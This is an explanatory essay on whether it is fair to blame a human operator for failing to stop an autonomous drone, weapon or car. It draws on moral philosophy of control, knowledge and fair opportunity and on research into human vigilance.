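# Is it fair to hold a human operator accountable for failing to stop an autonomous system?

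## Who holds the off switch, and what does holding that person accountable mean?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, a missile defence system, a delivery drone or a software agent (a program that works through a job on a computer by itself). Many of these systems have an operator, a person whose job is to watch the system and step in when something goes wrong. The operator has some kind of off switch, such as a brake pedal, a button or a typed command. When the system hurts someone and the operator did not use the switch, the operator may face public anger, dismissal, a lawsuit or a criminal charge. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about when that is fair, mostly because a person can have a switch and still have little power to prevent the harm.

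An invented case helps separate the parts of the problem. Ana works for a company that delivers parcels by drone. She sits in a control room some miles from the customers and watches one drone on a screen that shows a camera picture, a map and a few readings. Software flies the drone, but Ana has a stop button that signals it to break off and hover. The drone comes down towards a garden, drifts over the pavement and hits a woman walking past, breaking her arm. Ana never presses the button. The case leaves out how long the drift lasted, what the screen showed and where Ana was looking, because the verdict depends on each of these.

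Her job resembles that of the flight coordinator in a rule the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has proposed for drones that fly beyond anyone's line of sight. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* describes a coordinator who would oversee flights directly and "intervene to ensure safe conditions, if necessary", without needing a pilot's certificate. The final rule was still under federal review on 3 December 2026, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026).

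Such an accident is plausible. On 20 November 2026 an Amazon drone in a Detroit suburb delivered a bottle of shampoo, rose into a fibre-optic cable, lost a propeller and came down on a garage. No one was injured, though a woman was walking by and filming, according to CNN's *Amazon drone crashes into garage after delivering shampoo in Detroit-area neighborhood*. The head of a drone-traffic company said in *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable* that a pilot monitors drones of this model in flight. He talked about gaps in the mapping and the need for better detection on the aircraft. Nobody in either report asks what the pilot saw, though somebody probably would have if the drone had landed on the woman.

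### In, on and off the loop

Operators' jobs differ in how much the machine does before a person has a say, and much of the vocabulary for this comes from debates about weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), an early call for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, describes a human as "in the loop" if the weapon fires only on a person's command, "on the loop" if it selects and attacks targets itself but a person can override it, and "out of the loop" if it needs no human input. Wood (2026), an ethicist who defends some uses of such weapons, makes similar distinctions and uses "off the loop" for a system that nobody can guide or override after launch.

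Ana's drone could fly under any of these arrangements. In the loop, it would hover above the garden, send her a picture and wait for her to approve the descent. On the loop, which is Ana's actual role, it descends unless she stops it. Off the loop, she would enter the address and the no-fly areas in the morning and have no way of reaching the drone afterwards. If Ana does nothing, the in-the-loop drone stays up and the parcel is late, while the on-the-loop drone comes down. So an in-the-loop operator usually gets into trouble for approving an action, and an on-the-loop operator for not stopping one.

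These labels describe a system's design, and operators can have less control in practice than the design suggests. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon with a human on the loop as fully autonomous if the supervision was limited enough. It quoted Peter W. Singer, a writer on robotic warfare, on the C-RAM, an American gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells. Singer said the operator has half a second to override the gun, and that few operators will challenge what they take to be the machine's better judgment. Human Rights Watch could not establish whether the operator who "monitors" the German NBS Mantis, which can open fire within 4.5 seconds of detecting a target, has any power to override it. Operators whose approval is required can have just as little control. Israel's Iron Dome recommends a response to an incoming rocket, and the operator must decide almost instantly whether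 to fire.

People who supervise software agents often choose their own place on this scale. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, examined millions of interactions for a study published in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code*, experienced users tended to let the agent run without approving each step, but interrupted it more often when something looked unusual. This moved them from in the loop to on the loop, and the interruptions suggest that they were still paying attention.

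Watching live is also only part of oversight. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, describes users who steer an agent beforehand by setting its task and permissions, and who audit its work afterwards. Ana only watches live. A colleague set the routes, and someone else will read the logs.

### From a switch to a realistic veto

A realistic veto is the power to prevent a harm in practice. Six steps lie between Ana's button and an unhurt passer-by, and she has a realistic veto only if all of them hold:

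1. She notices that something is off. The drift has to show on her screen, and she has to be looking.
2. She understands it. A drone moving sideways may be dodging a branch or may have lost its position.
3. She decides to stop it instead of waiting for the software to correct itself.
4. She has permission. Some companies might reserve stops for a supervisor, or reprimand staff who stop too many flights.
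5. She acts, which means that her hand gets to the right button.
6. The drone responds, soon enough and in a way that keeps it off the pavement.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, arrive at nearly the same list by asking when a human overseer reduces risk. The overseer needs causal power (she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects), epistemic access (she knows enough about the situation and what to do in it), self-control (she can choose a course of action and follow through) and fitting intentions (she wants to prevent the harm). Noticing and understanding belong to epistemic access, deciding and acting to self-control, and the drone's response to causal power. The overseer has only a "pseudo-option" if the stop button is broken or her workplace disregards her interventions by default. Permission still deserves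 its own step, because an engineer can't fix the problem when the button works but a standing order forbids her to press it.

Sterz and colleagues treat self-control as partly a feature of the job. Their example is a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, whose work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) similarly argues that an employer cannot rule out bad intentions but can make good ones more likely by making the work motivating. On this account, Ana's self-control and intentions depend partly on whoever designed her shift.

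Every one of the six steps takes time, so time is not listed separately. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group critical of autonomous weapons, does list it. According to the international lawyer Heller (2023) in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, the committee holds that the person controlling a weapon needs full awareness of the situation, enough time to deliberate and a means of aborting the attack quickly. Suppose the drift becomes visible five seconds before the drone would hit the woman, and the drone takes two seconds to come to a hover. Ana then has three seconds to notice, understand, decide and press.

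Small weaknesses also add up. If each of the six steps worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, all six would work 0.9⁶ of the time, or about 53 per cent. The numbers are made up, but operators could have roughly even odds of stopping a system even when each step looks decent on its own.

### Five things that "accountable" can mean

Someone who wants to hold Ana accountable might want any of five things, and an argument that justifies one may not justify another.

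Moral blame is the judgment that Ana did wrong and is at fault. It does not require an institution, because the injured woman can blame Ana and Ana can blame herself. Roughly, it is fair only if Ana knew enough and had a reasonable chance to act.

Criminal punishment is heavier and usually depends on the accused person's state of mind. For war crimes, a strict example, Heller explains that a conviction requires intention, knowledge or in some cases recklessness, and that an honest mistake of fact rules it out, even a grossly negligent one. So if an autonomous weapon kills civilians in a way nobody foresaw, there may be nobody to punish. Heller adds that the same is true when the wind carries ordinary bombs off target, so the gap is not unique to autonomous weapons. Outside war, many countries punish some kinds of gross carelessness, but even there the broken arm alone would not make Ana a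 criminal.

Civil liability determines who must compensate the injured woman. It does not always require fault, and it may fall on the company rather than on Ana. The woman can have a fair claim to money even if no individual did anything wrong.

Workplace discipline is based on the employer's rules, and either discipline or blame can be fair without the other. Suppose Ana had left her desk without permission, but the drift lasted half a second, so her presence would have made no difference. Her employer can fairly discipline her for leaving, but blaming her for the injury is much harder to defend. Now suppose she was at her desk and hesitated, and the company had reprimanded her a month earlier for stopping flights needlessly. Discipline from that company looks unfair, but the injured woman had no part in discouraging Ana from stopping flights and may still have a complaint against her.

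Answerability is a person's duty to explain what they did and why, whether or not they are at fault. The proposed FAA rule would help enforce this duty by requiring companies to record the staff assigned to each flight and report any operation that causes more than $500 of damage. Investigators could use that record to find out whom to question, but being named in it would not establish guilt. Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026) reports that the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board are both investigating the Michigan crash. The monitoring pilot's account would be useful to them even if the pilot could not have done anything to prevent the crash.

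Suppose Ana's camera picture froze ten seconds before the impact while the other readings stayed normal. She deserves no blame or punishment, but she does owe an explanation, because the company needs to learn that its screens freeze. This makes answerability the easiest of the five to justify, although it becomes a heavier burden on operators once their explanations can be used as evidence for a prosecution.

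### The charge is that she did nothing

People blame Ana for an omission, her failure to stop the drone. A neighbour watching from his window also failed to stop it, but his failure isn't a blameworthy omission. Ana's situation differs because stopping the drone was her task and she had, or seemed to have, the means to do it. The law of war has a similar charge, command responsibility, under which a commander can answer for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Critics whom Heller discusses doubt that the doctrine covers autonomous weapons, since a machine is not a moral agent that could commit a crime.

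It is hard to tell afterwards why an operator didn't act. A log with no button press looks the same whether Ana was on her phone, had seen the drift and judged that the drone would correct itself, or was already reaching for the button. Telling these cases apart requires her account and ideally a recording of her screen. She may have been right to wait, given what she knew, because stopping a drone in the air is also risky.

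The case against Ana starts with her job. She agreed to stop the drone if it endangered someone, and she was paid to do so. The people under the flight path depended on her without having agreed to anything. The rarity of the danger does not help her case, because the post exists for rare dangers, as a lifeguard's does. Wood, though writing about people who deploy weapons, argues that control used badly is still control. A man who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun, but he is grossly negligent in how he uses it. By the same reasoning, if the button worked and Ana left it alone, she had control and neglected to use it. And if holding the post never made anyone accountable, it would be hard to say how the post protects the public.

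Her defenders can grant nearly all of this and still deny that she had control. Ana did not choose the drone's speed, the camera angle or the length of the warning. If the warning was as short as Singer's half second, she was formally on the loop but had no real chance to intervene. Sterz and colleagues hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control are together enough for moral responsibility, and that an overseer is effective exactly when she is morally responsible and also has fitting intentions. It follows that a well-meaning operator whose working conditions prevent her from being effective is not morally responsible either. On the same account, an operator who saw and understood the drift, could have stopped the drone and did not care is ineffective but fully responsible.

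Wood's argument also helps Ana more than it first appears. He says an operator may be able to intervene and still not understand the machine and its surroundings well enough to have real control. When he discusses negligence, he means the control held by the people who decide beforehand where, when and within what limits a system runs. In this story those people work in the company's planning office, and the man with the gun resembles them more than he resembles Ana.

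The remaining reply is that the operator should never have taken a job she could not do, which is a good reply if she knew she could not do it. But the proposed FAA rule would not require flight coordinators to hold a certificate. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that the rule would also move responsibility for training from individual pilots to the company. A new operator trained only by her employer has little reason to doubt that the job is possible. If she has already watched several near misses go by too fast to stop, she has good reason to doubt it, and if she then told nobody, she may be more at fault for those weeks of silence than for failing to press the button in the few seconds she had.

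## What makes it fair to blame someone for not stopping a machine?

Philosophers commonly set two conditions for blaming a person. She must have had enough control over what she did, and she must have known enough about it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), most philosophers consider both conditions necessary and together sufficient.

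Under the standard notion of control in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, a person had control if they could have acted otherwise. Ana, whose delivery drone drifted over a pavement and broke a passer-by's arm, had control in this sense if she could have stopped the drone in time.

Blame also seems to require several kinds of knowledge. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a gym wall and starts a treadmill while Mary is standing on it, and she falls and breaks her arm. For John to be to blame, it seems that he must have been aware that he was starting a treadmill (and not, say, turning on a light), what made this wrong, what might happen as a result, and that he could have done something else. Ana likewise has to know that the drone is drifting and that she is letting it drift, that people may be underneath, that one of them may get hurt,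 and that she could press the button instead. If she mistakes the drift for a routine correction, she doesn't know what she is letting happen.

Philosophers disagree about how conscious the knowledge has to be. Michael Zimmerman requires a conscious belief at the time of the act. Others also count beliefs that a person holds without having them in mind, because otherwise a babysitter who knows about a child's allergy, forgets it and serves the wrong food would have an excuse. The disagreement matters for operators because many of them were not thinking about danger when the machine went wrong. On Zimmerman's view, such an operator is to blame only if her ignorance resulted from something she knowingly did wrong, such as skipping her training. If she wasn't aware that skipping it was wrong, that choice must in turn be traced to an earlier knowing wrong, and there may not be one. Zimmerman's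 argument implies that people blame each other far too often.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart had more faith in ordinary practice. When someone breaks a vase and says that he just didn't think, most people reply that he should have. As Greenberg recounts in *'But What Does that Say About Me?'*, Hart thought this reply was justified in ordinary circumstances, provided the man had the normal capacity to think before acting and a fair chance to use it. We say that someone could not have helped it when we have evidence that his memory was defective, or that he could not tell a dangerous situation from a harmless one. Without such evidence, his failure to think is what we blame him for, so it doesn't excuse him.

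### A fair opportunity

*Fairness and the Architecture of Responsibility* (Brink and Nelkin, 2013) develops Hart's idea into a general account of blame, in which a person is blameworthy only if she had a fair opportunity to avoid doing wrong. She needs "normative competence", the ability to recognise reasons and act on them, and "situational control", meaning circumstances that let her use this ability. Insanity and immaturity undermine competence. Threats undermine situational control, as when someone drives a getaway car because a robber will hurt him if he refuses. They also give the example of a person who lacks situational control because the light is too dim for her to see somebody in need.

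Like the dim light, nearly all of Ana's possible excuses concern her situation, such as her screen, her button and the time she had, since nobody doubts that she is a competent adult. Brink and Nelkin complain that moral philosophers tend to neglect this situational side of responsibility in favour of people's inner capacities, and disputes over operators illustrate why it matters.

They insist that having an ability matters, whether or not the person uses it. If Ana could have attended to the drone but didn't, she is responsible for the failure. They also treat competence and situational control as matters of degree, which makes responsibility a matter of degree too. Having three seconds to act is a better opportunity than having one, but a much worse one than having thirty. They would like criminal courts to recognise partial excuses by allowing a verdict between guilty and not guilty.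 Operators seem natural candidates for this verdict, since many had some chance to prevent the harm, but not an easy one.

Husak (2025), in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?*, argues that Brink's version of the fair opportunity account can't explain why ignorance of wrongdoing bears on culpability. An operator might be thinking clearly and have a clear view of a drone straying off course, but believe it is best left alone because her trainers told her so. She seems less to blame than a colleague who knew better, although both had the same abilities and the same time to act.

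Greenberg accepts a different objection, made by the legal philosopher Andrew Simester, that failing to use a capacity doesn't always reflect badly on a person. Suppose Ana has watched carefully for six hours and her mind wanders for four seconds. She could have paid attention, but the lapse shows very little about how much she cares whether people get hurt. Greenberg would therefore blame someone only if her failure also shows ill will or too little good will. By this standard, Ana isn't to blame for her lapse but an operator who spends the afternoon on her phone is, which seems about right.

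Greenberg also discusses Joseph Raz, who held that we are responsible for slips only within our "domain of secure competence", the range of things we can do easily. Remembering to check one's brakes is normally in that range. Whether anyone can easily monitor a drone for hours when it almost never goes wrong is an empirical question. If people can't, many operators may not be responsible for their slips.

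### What follows if she could not have stopped it

Under a principle usually credited to Kant, "ought" implies "can". If Ana could not have stopped the drone, she had no duty to stop it, so she is not to blame for failing to.

The principle is sound enough for this purpose, but it excuses Ana from less than it seems to. A surgeon who gets drunk before an operation can't operate safely at nine o'clock, but that doesn't excuse him, because he could have stayed sober at seven. Ana also still had a duty to try, since she could press the button whether or not it worked. Her employer can write into her contract that she must prevent all collisions, and the clause may affect who pays for them, but under the principle it can't give her a moral duty to do the impossible.

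In *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014) begin with the case for giving people who ride in self-driving cars a duty to watch the road. If autonomous cars reduced accidents by 15 per cent, and making the person in the seat watch the road lowered the death rate by another 15 per cent, that person would seem to have a moral obligation to watch, even if it meant no naps and no sending the car off to park itself. The obligation would cover only dangers that he could reasonably have anticipated and reacted to in time.

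Their second step is to predict that dangerous moments will be hard to see coming once the cars drive at least as safely as the average human. A human driver may look tired or angry before he crashes, but software gives no such sign. A timely warning from the car would solve the problem, but they think it unrealistic to expect dangers predictable enough for one in cars that drive so well. According to German statistics for 2005 to 2009, there was about one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres. The passenger in a safer car would have to watch for something that happens perhaps once every 2 million kilometres, or about once in 130 years at 15,000 kilometres a year. He might also grab the wheel when nothing was wrong and cause a crash. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin doubt that people can do this job, but they leave the question to be settled by data.

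If people typically can't prevent such a death and the state holds them responsible anyway, it is announcing that a particular man let somebody die through his inattention. That is false if he never had a real chance to prevent the death. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin draw here on Simester and Andreas von Hirsch's work on the moral limits of the criminal law. Simester and von Hirsch argue that official condemnation comes with a "truth-constraint". They say that people have a moral right that the state not falsely label them as wrongdoers, and that convicting someone whose conduct was not wrongful is "moral defamation by the state". Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin apply the point to negligence as well as serious crimes, and to public accusations in general, though they think a false accusation is worst when it carries the state's authority.

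One merit of this argument is that it treats the accusation itself as an injury, not only the penalty. Even a one-euro fine would wrong the man, because the accusation behind it would still be false. The argument also explains why Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin can accept a tax or compulsory insurance for everyone who uses such cars, since charging people a premium doesn't accuse them of anything.

The argument is less secure where it moves between people in general and one particular person. Under it, a driver should not be responsible if "the average driver" had no real chance, in the case at hand or in principle. But if most operators would have missed the drift, and this one saw it with twenty seconds to spare and ignored it, then she did let it happen, and saying so does not defame her.

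The reverse problem is probably more common. Suppose operators catch one machine failure in five. Watching then saves lives, so the duty to watch is legitimate by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's standard. But some or all of the other four failures may have been impossible to catch, and blaming an operator for one of those would be defamation. Their proviso about reasonable anticipation rules out such blame, but only if somebody examines the individual case instead of relying on how useful operators are on average.

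They accept the duty most readily as an interim solution while the technology is new. They call it "morally indefensible" once people can no longer intervene effectively. Drone delivery is still in something like that early period, so Ana can hardly object to a duty to watch. She also has less reason to resent it than a car owner, who bought the car partly to be free of driving, whereas watching is her whole job. That makes the duty more reasonable in her case, but it doesn't help her react any faster.

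### The man, the child and the sharks

Some operators could have tried to stop the system but would have failed. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza devised a similar case in 1998, which *The Frankfurt Cases and Responsibility for Omissions* (Swenson, 2016) discusses at length. John is walking along a beach and sees a child drowning. He believes he could save the child without much effort, but he is lazy and decides not to. The child drowns. John doesn't know that sharks under the water would have eaten him before he reached the child.

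Almost everyone who considers the case says that John is responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save the child. *'Agential' and 'Outcome' Responsibility* (2010) draws this distinction using a similar story, in which a strong man on the shore would have tackled John if John had tried. John was in control of himself and so is answerable for what he decided, but most people say he is not responsible for the outcome.

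In Ana's case, a radio fault takes the place of the sharks. The link to her drone failed a minute before the drift began, and nothing on her screen shows it. She sees the drone heading for the pavement, believes that the button works and can't be bothered to press it. Not pressing it is exactly as bad as it would have been if the button had worked, because she thought it did and was ready to let a stranger get hurt. But the woman's arm would have broken whatever Ana did, so Ana is not to blame for the broken arm.

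In Fischer and Ravizza's variant, the sharks are in a pen, and a malicious observer would have released them if John had jumped in. In Ana's version, the button works, but the company's software cancels any stop that a supervisor hasn't confirmed. The philosopher Randolph Clarke offers a test that covers both variants, on which a person is responsible for not doing something only if she would have been able to do it had she intended to. Ana fails the test whether the link is dead or the software cancels her stop, so she is not responsible for failing to stop the drone.

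Someone who wants to blame Ana for the injury can reply with a famous example from Harry Frankfurt. A man called Black has secretly put a chip in Jones's brain that will make him vote for candidate A if he starts to lean the other way. Jones votes for A on his own, and the chip never does anything. Most people think Jones is responsible for his vote, although he could not have voted otherwise. Ana also acted for her own reasons, and the radio fault played no part in them, so it's unclear why the fault should excuse her when the chip doesn't excuse Jones.

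Clarke answers that an omission may be only the absence of an action, not an event, so it would not be surprising if different rules applied to it. Swenson finds this unconvincing because nobody has explained why a difference in metaphysics should change what it takes to be responsible. He thinks the two cases should be judged alike, and that if one verdict has to be given up, it should be the one on Jones, since he is more confident in his judgment about the sharks and that story is less far-fetched. Cova (2017) replies that Swenson has overlooked two basic conditions for responsibility, which he calls the performance and explanation conditions. The dispute is unresolved, but it is mainly about Jones. Despite their other disagreements, Fischer, Ravizza, Clarke and Swenson all agree that John is not responsible for failing to save the child.

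Tadros (2020), in *Distributing Responsibility*, describes a widespread view on which how fair it is to punish someone depends on how responsible she is for wrongdoing, while how fair it is to make her pay compensation depends on how responsible she is for the harm. On that view, if Ana was indifferent but her link was dead, she could deserve a severe reprimand and still owe the injured woman no compensation.

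### The case for blaming her anyway

The argument so far has focused on the last few seconds, when operators are easiest to sympathize with. The case for holding them accountable is stronger if it begins with earlier events.

Suppose Ana put on a film at two o'clock. At twenty past, the drone began to drift, with fifteen seconds' warning, and she didn't see it. When it hit the woman, Ana didn't know anything was wrong, but that is a poor excuse because she had made herself ignorant. The philosopher Holly Smith calls a choice like putting on the film a "benighting act". John, in the treadmill story, would have done something similar if he had thrown away the gym's operating booklet without reading it. Greenberg describes Raz's example of a driver who runs into the car ahead because he failed to check his brakes. In such cases, people are responsible for the later event because they are responsible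 for the earlier one.

The film is worse than the booklet or the brakes. Ana knew that watching the drone was her job, and she chose not to do it when she was under no pressure. At two o'clock she had none of the excuses operators have in an emergency, such as events moving too fast or a screen that is hard to interpret. If operators are ever to blame, this looks like the clearest kind of case.

It still matters whether watching the film made a difference. If the drift had lasted half a second, watching the film would still have been wrong, like leaving her desk or John's staying on the beach, but it wouldn't have caused the woman's broken arm.

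Real cases are seldom that clear, because an attentive person would usually have had only a chance of succeeding. Suppose attentive operators can stop a drone in this sort of drift six times out of ten. By watching her film, Ana then deprived the woman of a 60 per cent chance of getting home unhurt, and nobody will ever know whether this would have been one of the six. It would be too generous to excuse Ana entirely for the injury, but nobody knows enough to say that she caused it. She certainly exposed the woman to a risk she was there to reduce, and this is worse the more likely it is that paying attention would have prevented the injury. If that chance was only 5 per cent, little of the complaint against Ana remains, and the company should explain why it relied on so small a chance to protect the public.

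Working conditions can also make a lapse less free than it looks. An operator who reaches for her phone in the fifth hour of watching nothing happen has made a choice, but somebody else set the conditions, and they would wear down most people. On Brink and Nelkin's account, those conditions could partly excuse her. This excuse wouldn't apply to Ana if she started the film in the first ten minutes of her shift.

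#### Taking the job and the money

Ana also took on a duty when she accepted the job and its wage, and the people under the flight path relied on her to fulfill it. Nurses and bus drivers have duties of this kind, and many of them need the money just as badly as Ana does. Her consent still counts even though she had rent to pay. If poverty cancelled the duties of a job, the public could rely only on people who didn't need to work.

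A more serious objection is that she may not have known the terms. Perhaps she had two days of training, and nobody told her that the drone takes two seconds to come to a hover or that a typical drift lasts three. She agreed to watch and to press the button, but not to answer for whatever this can't prevent, because she had no idea how much that was. And if every firm in the business offers the same contract, her signature is poor evidence that she accepted its harsher clauses willingly. She still has a duty to do the job properly, but these objections rule out holding her liable as well for failing to do the impossible.

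Even with full and informed consent, a person can't take on fault in advance, at least if Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin are right that to blame someone is to state something about what she did. If I promise to pay for your window whoever breaks it, and a stranger breaks it, I owe you the money, but my promise doesn't mean I broke it. A person can, however, agree in advance to pay compensation, to resign or to explain what happened.

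This causes trouble for the boldest proposal about accepting responsibility beforehand. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that military robots that make their own decisions would be too independent for us to answer for them, yet too unlike us to be properly blamed themselves. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, reply that a person of sufficiently high standing could write a "blank check", accepting responsibility for whatever the robots do, even with no other causal connection to it, in return for the prestige of the office. The attraction of this bargain is that a specific person has agreed to answer for the robots before anything goes wrong.

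Agreeing in advance to accept the blame might suit a general or a chief executive, though even a general's agreement seems to justify a resignation better than it justifies guilt. It doesn't suit Ana, who has no high standing, gets no prestige, and signed a document that somebody else probably drafted. If a company treats the operator's contract as this kind of agreement, it puts the blame on the person with the least to gain from accepting it.

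#### What a choice is worth

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), gives a subtler account that doesn't depend on consent. In his example, a town has to dig up and move hazardous waste. Officials fence off the site and warn people to stay away, but one man goes in out of curiosity and breathes the fumes. Scanlon thinks the man has no complaint against the town because it did enough for him by giving him a good opportunity to stay safe, not because he agreed to be harmed or deserved it. Having a choice under good conditions is valuable, and someone who has had one can fairly be left to bear the consequences of choosing badly.

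Hieronymi (2020) remarks in *Fairness, Sanction, and Condemnation* that people often say a sanction is fair only if there was an adequate opportunity to avoid it, but rarely ask why. Scanlon's account suggests one answer, that the opportunity is itself the protection an institution owes to the people it may burden.

If Ana's employer gives her a clear picture, a reliable alarm, regular breaks and a firm promise that nobody will reprimand her for stopping a flight, but she still ignores the drone and loses her job, it is hard to see what she could complain about. This is probably the best argument for sanctions on operators, because under it the employer must provide those conditions first. If Ana has a poor picture and three seconds to act, the choice is worth little to her and shifts little of the burden onto her.

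Scanlon's account has two limits. First, it could justify dismissing Ana without showing that she was at fault, because Scanlon separates the question of who should bear a burden from the question of whether an action reflects on a person in a way that makes criticism appropriate. Second, in his example the man who ignored the warnings is the man who got hurt, but in Ana's case the woman whose arm was broken was walking down a street and had no choice in the matter. Ana's opportunity can settle what she and her employer may fairly do to each other, but it doesn't weaken the injured woman's claim.

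### Two inattentive operators

Ben, who works at the next desk, watches the same film for the same twenty minutes that afternoon. His drone drifts in the same way over an identical pavement, but nobody is there. Ana ends up in the local paper, while nothing happens to Ben. Thomas Nagel discussed such pairs as examples of moral luck, in which a person's moral standing seems to depend on something outside her control.

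Nagel used drivers as examples. A careless driver who hits nobody has a little to reproach himself with, but on Nagel's view he would have a great deal more if he had killed a child, even though his driving was no worse. A careful driver who kills a child that runs out from behind parked cars will feel terrible but has nothing to reproach himself with. Bernard Williams called this feeling "agent-regret" and distinguished it from both guilt and a bystander's horror. An operator who did everything right may well feel it too.

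Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin reject the view that luck affects how much blame people deserve only if they are at fault. They point out that no driver is absolutely without fault, since everyone who takes a car out knows that it might kill someone. Conduct ranges along a continuum from impeccable to outrageous, and they argue that it would be absurd for luck to count for nothing at the impeccable end but a tremendous amount after the slightest departure from it. This is a good objection to a theory in which the effect of luck increases suddenly, but it doesn't rule out a version of moral luck in which the effect grows gradually with the fault, so that a death resulting from slight carelessness adds only a little blame.

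Zimmerman holds that bad consequences increase the scope of a person's blame and not its degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* explain. Ana is to blame for more things than Ben, because she is also to blame for an injury, but she is not more blameworthy than he is. *How to (dis)solve Nagel's paradox about moral luck and responsibility* uses fair opportunity to remove the sense of paradox. Nagel's puzzle arises only if responsibility requires total control, which nobody has. Ana didn't control whether a woman was on the pavement, but she could have left the film off, and that is enough to make her responsible, though it doesn't make her worse than Ben.

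Zimmerman's distinction seems the most useful one for employers and courts. Under it, Ana can owe the woman an apology, and perhaps money, while Ben owes neither. It also implies that a company that dismisses Ana and never checks Ben's log is reacting to the broken arm rather than to how its operators behave. If watching the film deserves dismissal, both Ana and Ben deserve it.

### Four versions of Ana's afternoon

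In one case, the drone drifts for forty seconds. The alarm sounds and the picture is clear, but Ana looks at it and goes back to her sandwich. She had control, knowledge and a fair opportunity to act, and nothing would have prevented her from stopping the drone. She is to blame for the injury, whatever her contract says. She is less to blame if she looked hard and judged that the drone would correct itself, because then she didn't believe that she was letting anyone get hurt. How much less depends on how reasonable that belief was, and after thirty seconds of drifting it wasn't very reasonable. If she missed all forty seconds because of the film, she is to blame for the injury because she chose to watch it.

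If Ana had one second of warning, she would have been too late even with her finger on the button, because the drone needs two seconds to go into a hover. She is not to blame for the injury, even if she was watching a film. A report that she was "watching a film when the drone struck" would be accurate, but it would lead most readers to conclude falsely that her inattention broke the woman's arm. Announcing that conclusion would be defamation in Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's sense.

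**A dead switch.** If Ana pressed the button five times and nothing happened, she did what anyone could ask. If she never pressed it, out of indifference, she is accountable for not trying, like John on the beach. But if she noticed during the morning check that the link kept dropping out, and launched the drone anyway because reporting the fault would have meant an hour's delay, she is to blame for the injury even though she couldn't have stopped the drone that afternoon. How much blame she deserves depends on whether the company would have thanked her for the delay or punished her.

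**An alarm that is nearly always false.** In the hardest version, the alarm goes off fifty times a shift and is right once in 500 times, or about once every ten shifts. Ana hears it and assumes it is false, and the drone hits the woman.

Nobody could reasonably expect her to stop the drone at every alarm. She would have to halt it fifty times a day to catch one real danger every two weeks, and halting a drone in mid-air carries some risk of its own. But she could glance at the picture each time. At four seconds per alarm, that adds up to a little over three minutes a shift, which is not much to ask of someone whose job is to watch. If she glanced and the picture resembled an ordinary correction, she had good grounds for her mistaken belief and deserves little or no blame. If she didn't glance, she passed up an easy opportunity to check, and "I just didn't think" is as weak an excuse here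 as it was for the vase.

Even so, whoever set the alarm to be wrong 499 times in 500 was teaching the operator to ignore it. Brink and Nelkin's partial excuse fits her better than either conviction or acquittal. It also allows for differences between operators, since one who looked up for the first forty-nine alarms and missed the fiftieth has a much better excuse than one who muted the sound at the start of the shift.

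## Can a person notice the failure and react in time?

Whether Ana had a fair opportunity to stop the drone depends partly on how well people can monitor a machine. Psychologists have been testing this since the Second World War, when British airmen on patrol were missing submarines on their radar screens. Norman Mackworth sat volunteers in front of a blank dial with a pointer that moved round it in small, regular steps. About two dozen times an hour, the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, and the volunteer had to press a key. The jumps were easy to see, but people missed more of them as the two-hour session went on, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Much of it came within the first half-hour.

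### Fourteen years between accidents

A safety driver may have far less to catch than Mackworth's volunteers, who had a signal every few minutes. If a self-driving car matched the German rate from the previous section, one accident with injuries per 1.46 million kilometres, and averaged 50 km/h, it would run for 29,200 hours between such accidents. A safety driver who works 2,000 hours a year would wait over 14 years for one, on average. If she stayed in the job for three years and accidents happened at random, she would have roughly a one in five chance of encountering one.

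Worse accidents are much rarer. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) cites a Swedish rate of one crash with severe or fatal injuries per 39.1 million kilometres. At the same speed, driving that distance would take about 390 working years.

A firm that runs a thousand of these cars for 2,000 hours a year each should expect about 68 accidents with injuries a year, or more than one a week. The firm can therefore be almost certain that at least one of its operators will face an emergency this month, even though any particular operator is very unlikely to.

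Operators do get some practice at intervening, because self-driving cars brake for shadows or wander in their lane far more often than they injure anyone. An operator who has to correct the car every hour stays in practice. But she loses that practice as the software improves, and the failures that remain are mostly rare and serious.

Attention can fade in less than an hour. *Asleep at the automated wheel* compares people who drove themselves with people whose car drove for them. When the car drove, people's faces showed signs of fatigue after 15 to 35 minutes, and several people closed their eyes for long periods. Those who drove themselves showed similar signs only if they were short of sleep, and then only after about 40 minutes.

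### Why watching is harder than doing

A driver knows what the car is doing because she is controlling it, while someone who is only watching has to work it out. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this difference in 1995 by giving people a navigation task with varying amounts of help from an expert system, a program that recommends or makes decisions. When the program failed, people who had been leaving more of the work to it understood the situation less well and took longer to decide what to do. Endsley and Kiris attributed this mainly to the change from actively working on information to passively receiving it. Researchers describe such a person as "out of the loop", even if she has watched the screen the whole time.

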